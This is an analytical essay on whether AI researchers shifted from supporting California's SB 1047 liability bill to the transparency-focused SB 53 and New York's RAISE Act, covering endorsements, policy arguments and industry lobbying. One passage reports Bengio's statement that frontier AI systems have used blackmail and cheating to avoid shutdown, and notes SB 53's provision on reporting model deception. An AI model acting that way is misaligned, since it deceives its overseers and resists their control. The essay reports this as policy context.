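The signatories argued that AI changes too fast for traditional government agencies, and that independent experts could keep standards up to date. They also wanted to encourage innovation and give companies legal clarity. They wrote about preventing "real-world harm to persons and property", whereas the 2024 letter referred to catastrophic harm.

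Eight months earlier, the four professors had written that California could not "simply rely on companies' voluntary commitments", yet they were now supporting a system they described as "entirely voluntary". The two positions are partly compatible, because a company that joined would have to meet standards written with outsiders, which deals with Bengio's complaint about homework better than SB 53 does. But a company could stay out, and the most reckless would probably be the least interested in joining.

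The signatories also called SB 813 the "most responsive, well-designed model yet". Taken literally, this ranks SB 813 above SB 1047. It is the strongest evidence in these texts that the four had come to prefer a different approach, but it is still fairly weak. The letter does not mention SB 1047, and the 21 signatories included people from think tanks and a consultancy as well as universities. They acknowledged that they might disagree about other policies, and the wording they all agreed to sign may not be what any one of them would have chosen.

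When the four supported SB 813, Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 was still a narrow bill with no requirement to publish safety plans. Wiener didn't announce the transparency bill until July, so the four were not choosing SB 813 over it.

### Hinton and Bengio on SB 53

On 9 July 2025, the day Wiener expanded SB 53, the bill's co-sponsor Encode AI issued a press release with statements from Hinton and Bengio. Hinton said that AI's risks "could threaten us all", and that greater transparency about how companies address safety was "an important step towards addressing those risks".

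Bengio cited recent evidence that frontier AI systems sometimes use blackmail and cheating to avoid being shut down or to achieve other objectives. He said SB 53 would let California take "a step towards addressing these severe and potentially irreversible harms". He had not raised this evidence in his 2024 article. It fits SB 53 quite well, since the law requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them. But Bengio did not mention that provision, so it may not have been why he supported the bill.

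Neither mentioned liability, SB 1047 or anything SB 53 left out. Others gave fuller reasons in the same release. Encode AI's staff wrote that the bill would write into law promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another co-sponsor, said it would show how developers keep their systems secure.

These are advocacy groups' reasons, and appearing on the same page doesn't show that Hinton and Bengio shared them. Bengio probably agreed with the first, since he had written in Fortune that it was important to go "from voluntary to legal commitments". There is less evidence of what Hinton thought.

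The bill they praised in July was also stronger than the one Newsom signed, because legislators later removed its audits and cut its fines. But even the July version had no duty of reasonable care, so it lacked some of the "real teeth" that Hinton had wanted in 2024.

### Support for the RAISE Act

Hinton and Bengio backed New York's RAISE Act before they made their statements on SB 53. *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*, a news report on the legislature's vote of 12 June 2025, named both among the safety advocates who had championed the bill. In October, Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* again listed Hinton as a supporter.

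Nearly 40 experts signed a letter in July supporting the bill, according to the Brooklyn Eagle, a local newspaper, which suggests that support went well beyond a few famous researchers. But the number alone does not show how many of them had also supported SB 1047, so it can't be used to tell whether anyone changed their mind.

Anyone who signed in July would have been endorsing the bill the legislature passed in June. On 31 July, in *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, Gounardes (2025) was still calling for that bill to become law, and the talks with Hochul that rewrote it came later. The June text still required developers to hold back unreasonably risky models, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* listed as one of the bill's four guardrails. The post *consider calling the ny governor about the raise act*, which urged New Yorkers to lobby for the bill, pointed out that the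 June text no longer required outside audits.

Hinton and Bengio gave their support before the June vote, but exactly when is harder to determine. They may have first endorsed the stricter March draft or a later version.

In either case, supporting RAISE was a smaller concession than supporting SB 53. A researcher who still wanted the state to keep dangerous models off the market could back RAISE in the summer of 2025 without compromising on that point. That was no longer true of the version Hochul agreed to sign in December. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) quotes only the bill's sponsors, so it is not evidence that Hinton or Bengio supported the weaker law.

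The two researchers' reasons for backing RAISE are also unclear. Transformer did not quote Hinton, and took its main argument for the bill from Bores. He said companies had violated the spirit of safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023, and that some had released models without publishing safety information. He wanted the law to set a "basic floor of safety" so that competition would not push companies to take shortcuts. His argument resembles what the professors wrote about incentives in 2024, but it is a lawmaker's case for his own bill and may not be why the researchers supported it.

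### Russell, Barrett and Newman in September

Russell endorsed SB 53 after the legislature had passed it, when it needed only Newsom's signature. Wiener's staff included Russell's statement in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the following week, along with statements from two academics who had not signed the 2024 letter. Because the text could no longer change, all three were endorsing the final version. Hinton and Bengio had commented before the late-summer amendments, so of the four professors, only Russell clearly supported the bill that became law.

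Russell said that researchers and the leaders of major AI companies agreed that AI could soon cause catastrophes, yet these companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. The four professors had made almost the same comparison in 2024, but included hairdressers as well.

This is a good argument for having *some* law, but it doesn't help to choose between SB 1047 and SB 53. If anything, it favours SB 1047, the stronger bill, because a health inspector can close a dirty kitchen, while SB 53 gives California no power to stop the release of a dangerous model.

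Clark Barrett, a computer scientist who co-directs the Stanford Center for AI Safety, called SB 53 "a positive step toward finding that appropriate balance between progress and prudence". His description is vague enough to fit almost any moderate regulation.

Jessica Newman, who directs the AI Security Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley, said in a personal capacity that SB 53 would build on companies' voluntary commitments and produce public information that "helps surface signs of threats in a timely manner". Of the academics' statements on SB 53, hers comes closest to explaining how disclosure could make people safer. Her prediction could prove wrong if companies publish too little or too late.

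Andreas Stuhlmüller, chief executive of Elicit, which makes AI research tools, gave the clearest statement that California should gather evidence before making further policy. He said SB 53 would help provide the evidence needed for "informed policy decisions about AI". Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill would not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI, but none of the three academics said that this was an advantage.

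### Who supported which bill

The table covers the letters, articles, press releases and news reports discussed above. It leaves out people who spoke for a company or an advocacy group, such as Dan Hendrycks, who supported SB 1047 as executive director of the Center for AI Safety, whose affiliated Action Fund sponsored the bill. It includes all of SB 813's signatories because they signed a single letter, and lists those not from universities in a separate row. A dash means only that these sources do not name the person as a supporter.

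| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 813 (April 2025) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE (2025) | When they appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Letter and article | Letter | July statement | Named in the press | Both years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Letter and statement | Letter | July statement | Named in the press | Both years |
| Stuart Russell | Letter | Letter | September statement | – | Both years |
| Lawrence Lessig | Letter | Letter | – | – | Both years, but not for SB 53 or RAISE |
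| Clark Barrett | – | – | September statement | – | 2025 only |
| Jessica Newman | – | – | September statement | – | 2025 only |
| Ajay Agrawal, Anthony Aguirre, David Danks, Gillian Hadfield, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Kartik Hosanagar, Mark Nitzberg, Alex Pentland, Peter Railton, Adam Russell, Jacob N. Shapiro, S. Craig Watkins | – | Letter | – | – | 2025 only |
| Gregory Allen, Kay Firth-Butterfield, Samuel Hammond, Andrew Hickl, Steve Omohundro | – | Letter | – | – | 2025 only |

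All four professors remained publicly active on AI policy after SB 1047. Lessig was the least visible, as he backed SB 813 but is not among the named supporters of either transparency bill. That doesn't mean he opposed them. He is a law professor, and campaigners who wanted someone to describe the dangers of AI had more obvious choices.

These sources record no earlier position for Barrett, Newman or the SB 813 signatories other than the four professors, so they offer little evidence of whether those people changed their minds. Some of them may well have supported SB 1047 elsewhere. Only Bengio, Hinton and Russell appear in support of both SB 1047 and SB 53. They are unusually prominent, but three people are too few to support a broad claim that "AI researchers" moved from liability to transparency.

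### From "bare minimum" to "important step"

The researchers' change in wording looks like a retreat. In 2024 the professors called SB 1047 the "bare minimum". In 2025 Hinton called greater transparency an "important step", and Barrett called SB 53 a "positive step".

But the professors had used similar language about SB 1047. In their letter, Bengio and colleagues called the bill "an important and reasonable first step", and Bengio described it in Fortune as "a positive and reasonable step". The word "step" therefore doesn't show that anyone had lowered their expectations by 2025.

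The researchers stopped mentioning the minimum they had set in 2024. None of them said that SB 53 met it, and none retracted it. Their position was still consistent, because a bill that falls short of a minimum can be a step towards safety. Hinton's statement fits this reading, because he praised transparency without suggesting that it would be enough. He and Bengio went on to join a 2026 call for an international AI regulator, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

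The three professors did not ask for liability in their SB 53 statements, but this is weak evidence that they no longer wanted it. Campaign staff decide whom to quote, may suggest the wording, and have no reason to print a complaint that their bill is too weak. A researcher with only two sentences is also unlikely to use one on a bill the governor has already vetoed.

It is more telling that Hinton, Bengio and Russell did not say SB 53 was better than SB 1047. A statement from a famous supporter of the vetoed bill who now preferred a lighter one would have helped persuade Newsom to sign, so Wiener and the co-sponsors would have had good reason to publish it. They did publish similar reassurances from other people, such as the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, who praised SB 53 in Encode AI's release for deterring egregious practices "without interfering with innovation". If any of the three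 researchers had concluded that SB 1047 went too far, these press releases would have been a natural place to say so.

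## The case that judgment moved towards transparency first

Hinton, Bengio and Russell did not say they had come to prefer a lighter law, so most of the evidence for a change of judgment must come from other people. After the veto, the academics advising Newsom and two writers who had disagreed about SB 1047 all argued for starting with disclosure. Some of the bill's critics then accepted a law that followed much of the academics' advice.

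### Gathering evidence first

The argument starts from uncertainty about how dangerous AI will become, and how soon. Bengio led the International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Governments that act early on thin evidence may make useless or unnecessary rules, but if they wait for better evidence, they may act too late.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), the working group's final report, built on this dilemma. It described already clear evidence of some harms, such as scams using cloned voices, and growing but still partial evidence that AI could enable biological attacks or escape human control. Some experts thought such risks were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months.

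This uncertainty makes it hard to say what reasonable care requires. Suppose a developer spends three weeks testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Bommasani and colleagues thought AI evaluation was not yet a rigorous science, so a court would have had few accepted standards for judging whether that testing was enough. Frazier (2025) complained more broadly in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* that liability based on reasonableness "often struggles to adequately address harms caused by AI".

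This is the weakest part of the argument. A court can find a surgeon negligent in a new kind of operation, even if no regulator has published instructions for it, by asking what a sensible surgeon would have done with the knowledge available at the time. SB 1047 would have worked in much the same way. A better objection is that developers who can't predict a court's answer may hold back useful products out of caution.

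The case for disclosure itself is stronger. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, and in 2024 they published little of it. Bommasani and colleagues cited an index that scored 14 major developers on transparency. The developers averaged 31 percent for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15 percent for disclosing what happens once people use their models. Companies already produce much of this information for their own purposes, so publishing it should be fairly cheap, and incident reports cost a company almost nothing until it has an incident.

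Researchers were making this argument before the veto. In April 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues) proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society, partly so that policymakers could design better-targeted rules. Its co-authors included Gillian Hadfield, who later signed the SB 813 letter, and Thomas Woodside, whose organisation later co-sponsored SB 53.

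Stricter rules can follow transparency requirements if the evidence supports them. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that knowing developers' safety practices would help governments judge whether further government action was needed. The AI company Anthropic also argued that disclosure could help policymakers "determine if further regulation is warranted", though a company has its own reasons to prefer light regulation at first.

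Disclosure could make liability work better. Under SB 1047, courts would have compared a developer's safety plan with those of similar developers, which is easier once they all have to publish one. So someone could accept the argument for starting with transparency and still want liability later.

The main doubt about starting with transparency is whether stricter rules will ever follow. SB 53 doesn't specify any finding that would trigger them. The legislature could have committed, for example, to requiring audits once a developer reported that its model gave substantial help with biological weapons. Without such a commitment, opponents of regulation can keep asking for more evidence.

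### Ball and Kokotajlo

Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a transparency-first programme in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), 16 days after the veto of SB 1047. Ball, a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, was a prominent critic of the bill. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who ran the non-profit AI Futures Project, had supported it.

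They proposed that companies do four things, either voluntarily or because the law required it:

- tell the public when they first observe a major new capability in a model, possibly through a federal body that would keep the company anonymous
- publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow
- publish their safety cases, which explain why they think a model won't cause a catastrophe, without needing a regulator to approve them
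- protect whistleblowers, using SB 1047's final text as a starting point

On the last proposal, Ball and Kokotajlo thought SB 1047's whistleblower protections had "ended up reasonably close to the ideal", even though Ball had opposed the bill.

They supported transparency for reasons besides helping regulators. They argued that the public cannot deliberate about AI policy without knowing what companies are building. They also worried that a few companies, and perhaps some senior officials, might be the only ones who knew about a system of world-changing power. Both reasons support transparency even if no stricter law follows.

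Kokotajlo and Ball called transparency "lower-downside" than other regulation, which is a judgment about policy, and more likely to win wide support, which is one about politics. Kokotajlo could have joined Ball for either reason. The article is poor evidence that he had changed his mind about SB 1047, since the two wrote that they "disagree still" about its merits.

Their programme was also more demanding than SB 53 in some ways. SB 53 doesn't require a company to publicly announce a new capability while the model is still in development, or to publish the principles it trains the model to follow.

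### The California report

The working group released a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and published the final version on 17 June. Its members took no position on any particular bill. They described their approach as "trust but verify", meaning that the state should use developers' expertise while ensuring that outsiders can check what developers claim. They defended this largely with historical examples.

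Bommasani and colleagues' most detailed example was tobacco. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and cigarette companies' own research confirmed it, but the companies funded public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first regulation, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Decades of lawsuits followed. In 1998 the four largest companies reached a settlement with state governments that cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. The researchers concluded that earlier disclosure, backed by independent checks, could have protected smokers and spared the companies much of this litigation.

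But the tobacco case also supports liability. By the group's own account, litigation finally brought the companies' evidence to light. The 1966 rule was itself a disclosure law, but it was too weak to inform smokers of what the companies knew. The group also noted that weak federal regulation preempted tougher state efforts. A modest transparency law may therefore do little good and even hinder a better one.

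The group's second example was internet security. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program that infected between 5 and 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. A court convicted him, but the weaknesses he had exploited remained. Bommasani and colleagues described litigation as "an inherently reactive and piecemeal process", the closest they came to arguing directly against relying on the courts. The example is weak evidence about developer liability, though, because the government prosecuted the person who misused the network, and the people who had built the insecure systems did not have to pay for the damage. They might have fixed the weaknesses sooner if they had expected to pay.

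The third example was oil companies' research on climate change. In 1968, scientists working for the industry's trade association warned of melting ice caps and rising seas, and ExxonMobil's researchers later predicted warming fairly accurately. The industry still emphasised doubt in public. The group concluded that companies should not be the only ones to assess the risks of their own products.

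They also cited pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as examples of regulation that had worked. None of these is mainly about transparency. A builder in California can't use 12-inch steps in a staircase, even if he publishes his reasons. The group used these cases to show that industries can thrive under binding rules, which supports SB 1047's approach at least as well as SB 53's.

#### What the group recommended

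The group wanted developers to disclose how they obtain training data, manage risks, protect their models from theft and test models before release. They also wanted more information about how people use AI after release. They generally preferred public disclosure over disclosure to government alone, because journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to notice harm.

The group thought disclosure was not enough without outside assessment, since developers don't fully understand their own models and have commercial reasons to play down problems. Many companies' terms of service allowed them to ban or even sue independent researchers who tested their models for dangerous behaviour. The group therefore supported protecting researchers who do such testing in the public interest from legal liability. This protection would not extend to developers.

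The group suggested that lawmakers consider whistleblower protections for employees who report a danger even if their company has broken no law. It also recommended mandatory incident reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users. It advised starting with a narrow definition of a reportable incident, so that important reports don't get lost among trivial ones, and reviewing the definition as evidence comes in. SB 53's narrow definition is consistent with the first half of this advice.

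SB 53 follows the group less closely on verification. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed yearly audits, starting in 2030, to carry out the group's advice on outside assessment. The law Newsom signed omits those audits, so it lacks much of the checking that the group thought transparency needed.

The group said very little about liability. They observed that companies with good, independently verified safety practices could reduce their exposure to lawsuits, and that secretive companies would probably face more. They acknowledged that transparency alone "does not guarantee accountability or redress", but they didn't compare a disclosure law with a duty of care or estimate what either would cost. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* said their recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had vetoed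 but lacked "any serious discussion of legal liability".

This omission matters because Wiener's office amended SB 53 to "more closely align" with the report, as Tech Policy Press noted. The report gives good reasons to require disclosure, but none for choosing it over liability. A supporter of SB 1047 could agree with nearly all of the report without giving up any earlier view.

### SB 1047's critics in 2025

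Li is the clearest example of a critic who accepted the new approach. In her August 2024 article, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* (Li, 2024), she objected that SB 1047 would hold the original developer liable when someone else misused its model. She argued that developers would "pull back and act defensively" because they could not predict every use. A compulsory "kill switch", in her view, would discourage people from building on open models, which would hurt universities in particular. She thought the bill's thresholds were arbitrary and complained that it ignored bias and deepfakes.

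The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought Li's criticism misrepresented the bill. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, he replied that developers wouldn't have to predict every use of their models. They would only need reasonable safeguards against a few severe harms, and they had already promised much of this voluntarily. Marcus was right that the bill was narrower than Li suggested, but a developer could still have faced a lawsuit after someone else misused its model.

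Li also wrote that she was "not anti-AI governance" and offered to work with Wiener on a better bill. SB 53 met two of her main objections by leaving out a duty of care covering other people's misuse and a requirement to be able to shut models down. It still uses a computing threshold and doesn't deal with bias or deepfakes.

Li therefore did not have to change her mind to join Cuéllar and Chayes in welcoming the law in the statement published by the California governor's office.

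Ball had also come to accept some regulation of frontier developers, though he may never have opposed it in principle. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which he co-wrote before joining the White House's science office, argues that such laws should cover large developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. SB 53's revenue threshold is a step in that direction. The California working group was more sceptical of company-wide thresholds, because a small company can build a powerful model.

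Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, opposed SB 1047 and remained critical of state AI bills in 2025. In *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation* (Ng, 2025), he compared SB 1047 to holding a hammer's maker liable for what people do with the hammer. He said New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature had just passed, also placed "ambiguous and unreasonable requirements" on developers. He was disappointed that Congress had not stopped states from regulating AI, although he thought a two-year pause on the most problematic proposals might have been more realistic than a ten-year ban. He didn't mention SB 53, which Wiener was turning into a transparency bill at about the same time.

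Ng also thought that governments should understand AI before regulating it, but he wanted a pause in regulation while regulators learned about the technology's real risks and benefits. The working group wanted laws that would help them learn. They disagreed about whether regulators could find out enough without compelling companies to tell them. The group had the better argument, because developers were disclosing so little in 2024 and a pause wouldn't have given regulators access to companies' test results.

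LeCun's views on the 2025 bills are harder to establish. Newsom's announcement of SB 53 quoted Li but not LeCun, and LeCun's opposition to SB 1047 doesn't show what he would think of a law without that bill's liability provisions.

Organisations were divided too. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the free-market Reason Foundation, called SB 53 "a better first step" than the "heavy-handed" SB 1047. The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, campaigned against the version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature had passed, warning of a "chilling effect" on open-source development. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53 in July even though it had no duty of care. So removing liability won over some of SB 1047's opponents, but not all.

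### Did SB 1047's supporters move?

SB 1047's academic supporters did not disown it in their 2025 statements. The most visible change that year was in the legislation, and some critics accepted the result.

Bengio called for disclosure in 2025. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quoted him saying "we need more transparency in managing AI risks". But SB 1047 would also have required published safety plans and audits, so he could say this without having changed his mind. The quote doesn't show that he thought transparency should come first or that liability was a mistake.

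The California report lists Bengio and Lessig as reviewers of its draft, along with Jessica Newman, who later endorsed SB 53. Bengio and Lessig, two of SB 1047's most prominent supporters, therefore knew the working group's argument and had a chance to influence it. But they may not have agreed with it, since academics regularly review work they think is mistaken, and the list doesn't record what anyone said.

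It would also be strange if new evidence had pushed supporters towards a weaker law. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown even between their draft in March and their final report in June. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Anyone who already thought in 2024 that the risks justified a duty of care had more reason to want one after these findings.

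People who wanted stronger laws used the report this way. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation quoted its passage on growing risks in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), and argued that "mere transparency is insufficient". A New York State Senate press release in support of the RAISE Act quoted the working group's warning that the opportunity to establish effective rules might not last. At that point the Act went well beyond disclosure, because it still barred the release of unreasonably risky models.

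Scott Singer, one of the California report's two lead writers, co-wrote *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025), which says that state bills had shifted away from liability "partly in response to the controversy over SB-1047". The remark comes in a comparison of SB 53 and RAISE with a Michigan bill from Sarah Lightner, a Republican legislator, that combined disclosure with yearly audits. This explanation concerns what lawmakers proposed, so it can't settle what the researchers thought. But it does make the spread of transparency bills weak evidence that experts had changed their minds.

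Kokotajlo is the supporter most likely to have changed his position. While Congress was debating whether to block state AI laws, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the federal RISE Act (a different bill from New York's RAISE Act). It offered developers protection from liability if they published details of their models, including specifications for how the models should behave. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that Kokotajlo's organisation had been consulted on the RISE Act and tentatively endorsed it. That suggests he was willing to accept less liability for developers in exchange for more transparency.

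In August 2025 Kokotajlo also signed a letter supporting SB 53, which didn't require that trade. The letter, published by Encode (2025), described the bill as a way to "address and gather more evidence about" catastrophic risks, and matched its provisions to the working group's recommendations one by one. It did not mention SB 1047. Kokotajlo may have come to value disclosure more than liability, but he signed for an independent research organisation, and his choices are not evidence of what Bengio, Hinton or Russell believed.

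## The case that it was a tactical retreat

If the professors still believed what they had written in August 2024, they may have supported weaker bills a year later simply because no stronger bill could become law. On this view, they still wanted SB 1047's duty of care but saw that the governor would not accept it, so they backed bills that he would. The political constraints are well documented, but the researchers' reasoning is not.

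### A governor with a veto

California's legislature can override a veto if two-thirds of the members of each house vote to do so. SB 1047 had passed the Senate with more than that, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of the 54 needed. Any successor therefore had to be acceptable to Newsom.

Wiener was open about adjusting to this. Zeff (2025), in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, asked him what he would say to Governor Newsom, who had SB 53 on his desk. Wiener answered "We heard you" and said Newsom had "laid out a path, and we followed that path". A month later, after the bill was signed, he spoke to two law professors in Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025), *Scaling Laws*. He described SB 1047 as a liability law, said "That didn't fly", and gave this as the reason SB 53 was a transparency law.

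Wiener also said that he started the second bill with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, its whistleblower protections and a planned public computing cluster called CalCompute, and waited for the governor's working group to report before adding anything else. He had therefore left liability out before the experts made their case for disclosure, so their arguments don't explain why he dropped it, though they may explain why he never put it back.

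Public opinion was not the obstacle, according to Wiener. He told Frazier and colleagues that polls, including one that supporters and opponents of SB 1047 ran together, had put support at close to 80 percent, though Frazier doubted that polls on such an unfamiliar subject mean much. Wiener said the fight had still been "exceptionally painful" and that he had lost some of his own backers over it.

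Money may have mattered more to Newsom than polls. Jim Steyer, who founded the advocacy group Common Sense Media, said of him: "He needs money from the tech industry. That's really the equation." Steyer was guessing at the governor's motives from the outside. Transformer, which repeated the remark, also reported that Dean Ball put the chance of SB 53 becoming law at about 75 percent. If he was right, even a bill without liability had a one in four chance of failing, so its supporters had little room to ask for more.

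Advocates wrote with Newsom in mind. In the August letter that Encode AI (2025) published, they called the report he had commissioned the foundation of SB 53 and pointed out that fines could more than cover the cost of enforcing the bill.

### The threat from Washington

State lawmakers also had to worry that Congress would override whatever they passed. In the first half of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The Center for AI Safety reported that the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, then made the moratorium a condition for receiving billions of dollars in federal broadband funding. That change might have allowed the moratorium to survive the Byrd rule, which keeps non-budget matters out of such bills.

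Minkin (2025) calculated in *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes, Big Tech's lobbying is relentless* that eight of the largest technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in those six months. That total covers every issue they lobbied on, so it is weak evidence of what they spent on the moratorium. A bipartisan group of 260 state legislators wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium, and Encode AI organized five open letters representing more than 150 organizations in total. Gounardes called the proposal "abdication" in a statement that the New York State Senate published. The attempt ended with the Senate's 99-to-1 vote in July.

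The moratorium would have blocked strict and mild state laws alike, so it gave states a reason to hurry but no direct reason to drop liability. It did give them an indirect one, because companies have less reason to lobby for preemption of a law they can live with, and such a law is a more plausible model for Congress. When Newsom signed SB 53, Gounardes and Bores said the two states could create a "de facto national standard", according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported that Wiener also thought SB 53 would make a good national standard.

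The timing also fits this part of the tactical case poorly. Hinton and Bengio endorsed SB 53 about a week after the Senate rejected the moratorium. They had backed the stronger RAISE Act in June, while the moratorium was still pending.

Preemption returned in December, when supporters of a moratorium failed to get it into the annual defence bill and President Trump signed an executive order instead, on 11 December. The order directed the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that kept them. It came too late to have influenced any of the researchers' known endorsements. It also came too late to explain Governor Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act, which she had sent to legislators two days earlier, although Trump had already announced that an order was coming. The New York Law Journal (2025) treated her decision to sign any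 bill at all as an act of defiance.

### Late cuts in Sacramento

About two weeks before the final vote on SB 53, legislators dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. In early September, they also cut back the bill's fines, incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

It is hard to find out who asked for which changes. The California State Assembly's committee analysis attributes them to opponents in general, without linking any to a particular request. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* went further than anyone else in trying to trace them. Wiener's staff told its reporter that the senator had held discussions with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Wiener himself said he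 could not remember the details of the end-of-session rush. His office declined to name the people involved, and the legislature withheld its correspondence under a legal exemption.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team over the whistleblower clause, asking them to consider the damage if insiders revealed trade secrets or attacked the companies in the press. Nobody has described similar pressure over the audits or the revenue threshold. The higher threshold helped developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, so smaller companies and their investors had the most obvious interest in it. It made no difference to OpenAI or Google, which are far above it. The point about smaller companies is only an inference, and Wiener told Zeff that start-ups had been less engaged than in 2024.

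Transformer reported that the industry complained mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public. Companies objected to needless paperwork, the exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. In 2024 they had warned that liability would crush start-ups. Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, concluded that "some of these folks are just never going to be happy".

Some early supporters regretted the cuts. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, found the narrower protection "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, told the San Francisco Public Press that if California never passed another AI safety law, this one was "nowhere near good enough". But Gandhi defended the narrower clause as a fair balance between protecting the public and protecting companies' secrets, so not all the advocates saw the final bill as a painful compromise.

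None of these accounts mentions an academic researcher who objected to the cuts or withdrew support. After legislators made the cuts, Russell urged Newsom to sign the bill.

### The rewrite in Albany

New York's bill lost its audits much earlier. In a May 2025 letter published by the R Street Institute, trade associations and other groups singled out the clause requiring "annual independent audits". The clause was gone by the time the bill passed in June. This sequence suggests the pressure worked, though Bores had also been collecting comments from companies for months. He told Transformer that he had sent leading AI developers a draft in autumn 2024 and another that December, and that some had responded in detail. Venture capital groups in California had declined to suggest changes, he said, and later became some of the biggest spenders against the bill.

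Transformer added up part of that spending. The American Innovators Network, a lobby group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York in 2025. One contract was for "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to speak up for "responsible AI". The group also spent more than $100,000 on online ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads about the Act alone cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than six million times.

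Other groups joined in:

- The AI Alliance, whose members include universities as well as companies, spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements in about a month, according to Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*.
- Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, as Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported.
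- Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had more than $100 million to spend on elections across the country. It released its first advertisement attacking Bores, who was running for Congress, in the same week that Hochul sent her rewrite.

In a New York State Senate release, the RAISE Act's sponsors said opponents had spent "millions." The itemized sums for New York total well under $1 million, but they exclude what the large companies paid their own lobbyists. The $100 million fund was for elections in general, so it shouldn't be counted as money spent against the bill.

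The bill's supporters raised money too. In October, Bores co-hosted a dinner for Hochul's re-election campaign that brought in nearly $250,000. The San Francisco Public Press (2026) wrote that the guests included prominent AI experts but did not name them. The investor Ron Conway and the trade group Tech:NYC, which wanted a weaker bill, also held fundraisers for her. Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, reported that sources suspected Hochul of letting the bill sit for months to get as much as possible from both sides. Her spokesperson said that donations "have no impact on government decisions".

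On 9 December, Hochul sent legislators her proposal to replace the RAISE Act's text with California's. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act...* cites one person who said the message was "Take it or leave it" and another who saw little difference between this version and a veto. The comparison to a veto is exaggerated but reasonable, because the big developers already had to obey SB 53 in California, and a copy would mostly have let New York's attorney general punish them as well.

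Julie Samuels, who runs Tech:NYC, had publicly asked New York to match California. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) quotes her statement that if it did, "we've just created a national standard". But Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of RAISE's wording in private talks, and that Hochul's draft ignored those preferences. If so, the governor went further than the local industry lobby had asked. Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* reports that Bores attributed the rewrite to pressure from Big Tech.

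Supporters kept pushing for the stronger text until the last week. On 12 December the Tech Oversight Project (2025) published a letter from New York parents, some of whom had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media, urging Hochul to sign the bill "as passed". Legislative leaders would not accept an exact copy of SB 53, and a veto looked likely for a few days until the two sides compromised.

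Gounardes later described the bargaining in terms that fit the tactical case. He told the San Francisco Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists, and that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and "we could not get them to see our point of view". He said he was happy with where they had ended up but "not satisfied that this is the end of the conversation", and that he and Bores might come back to fix the law.

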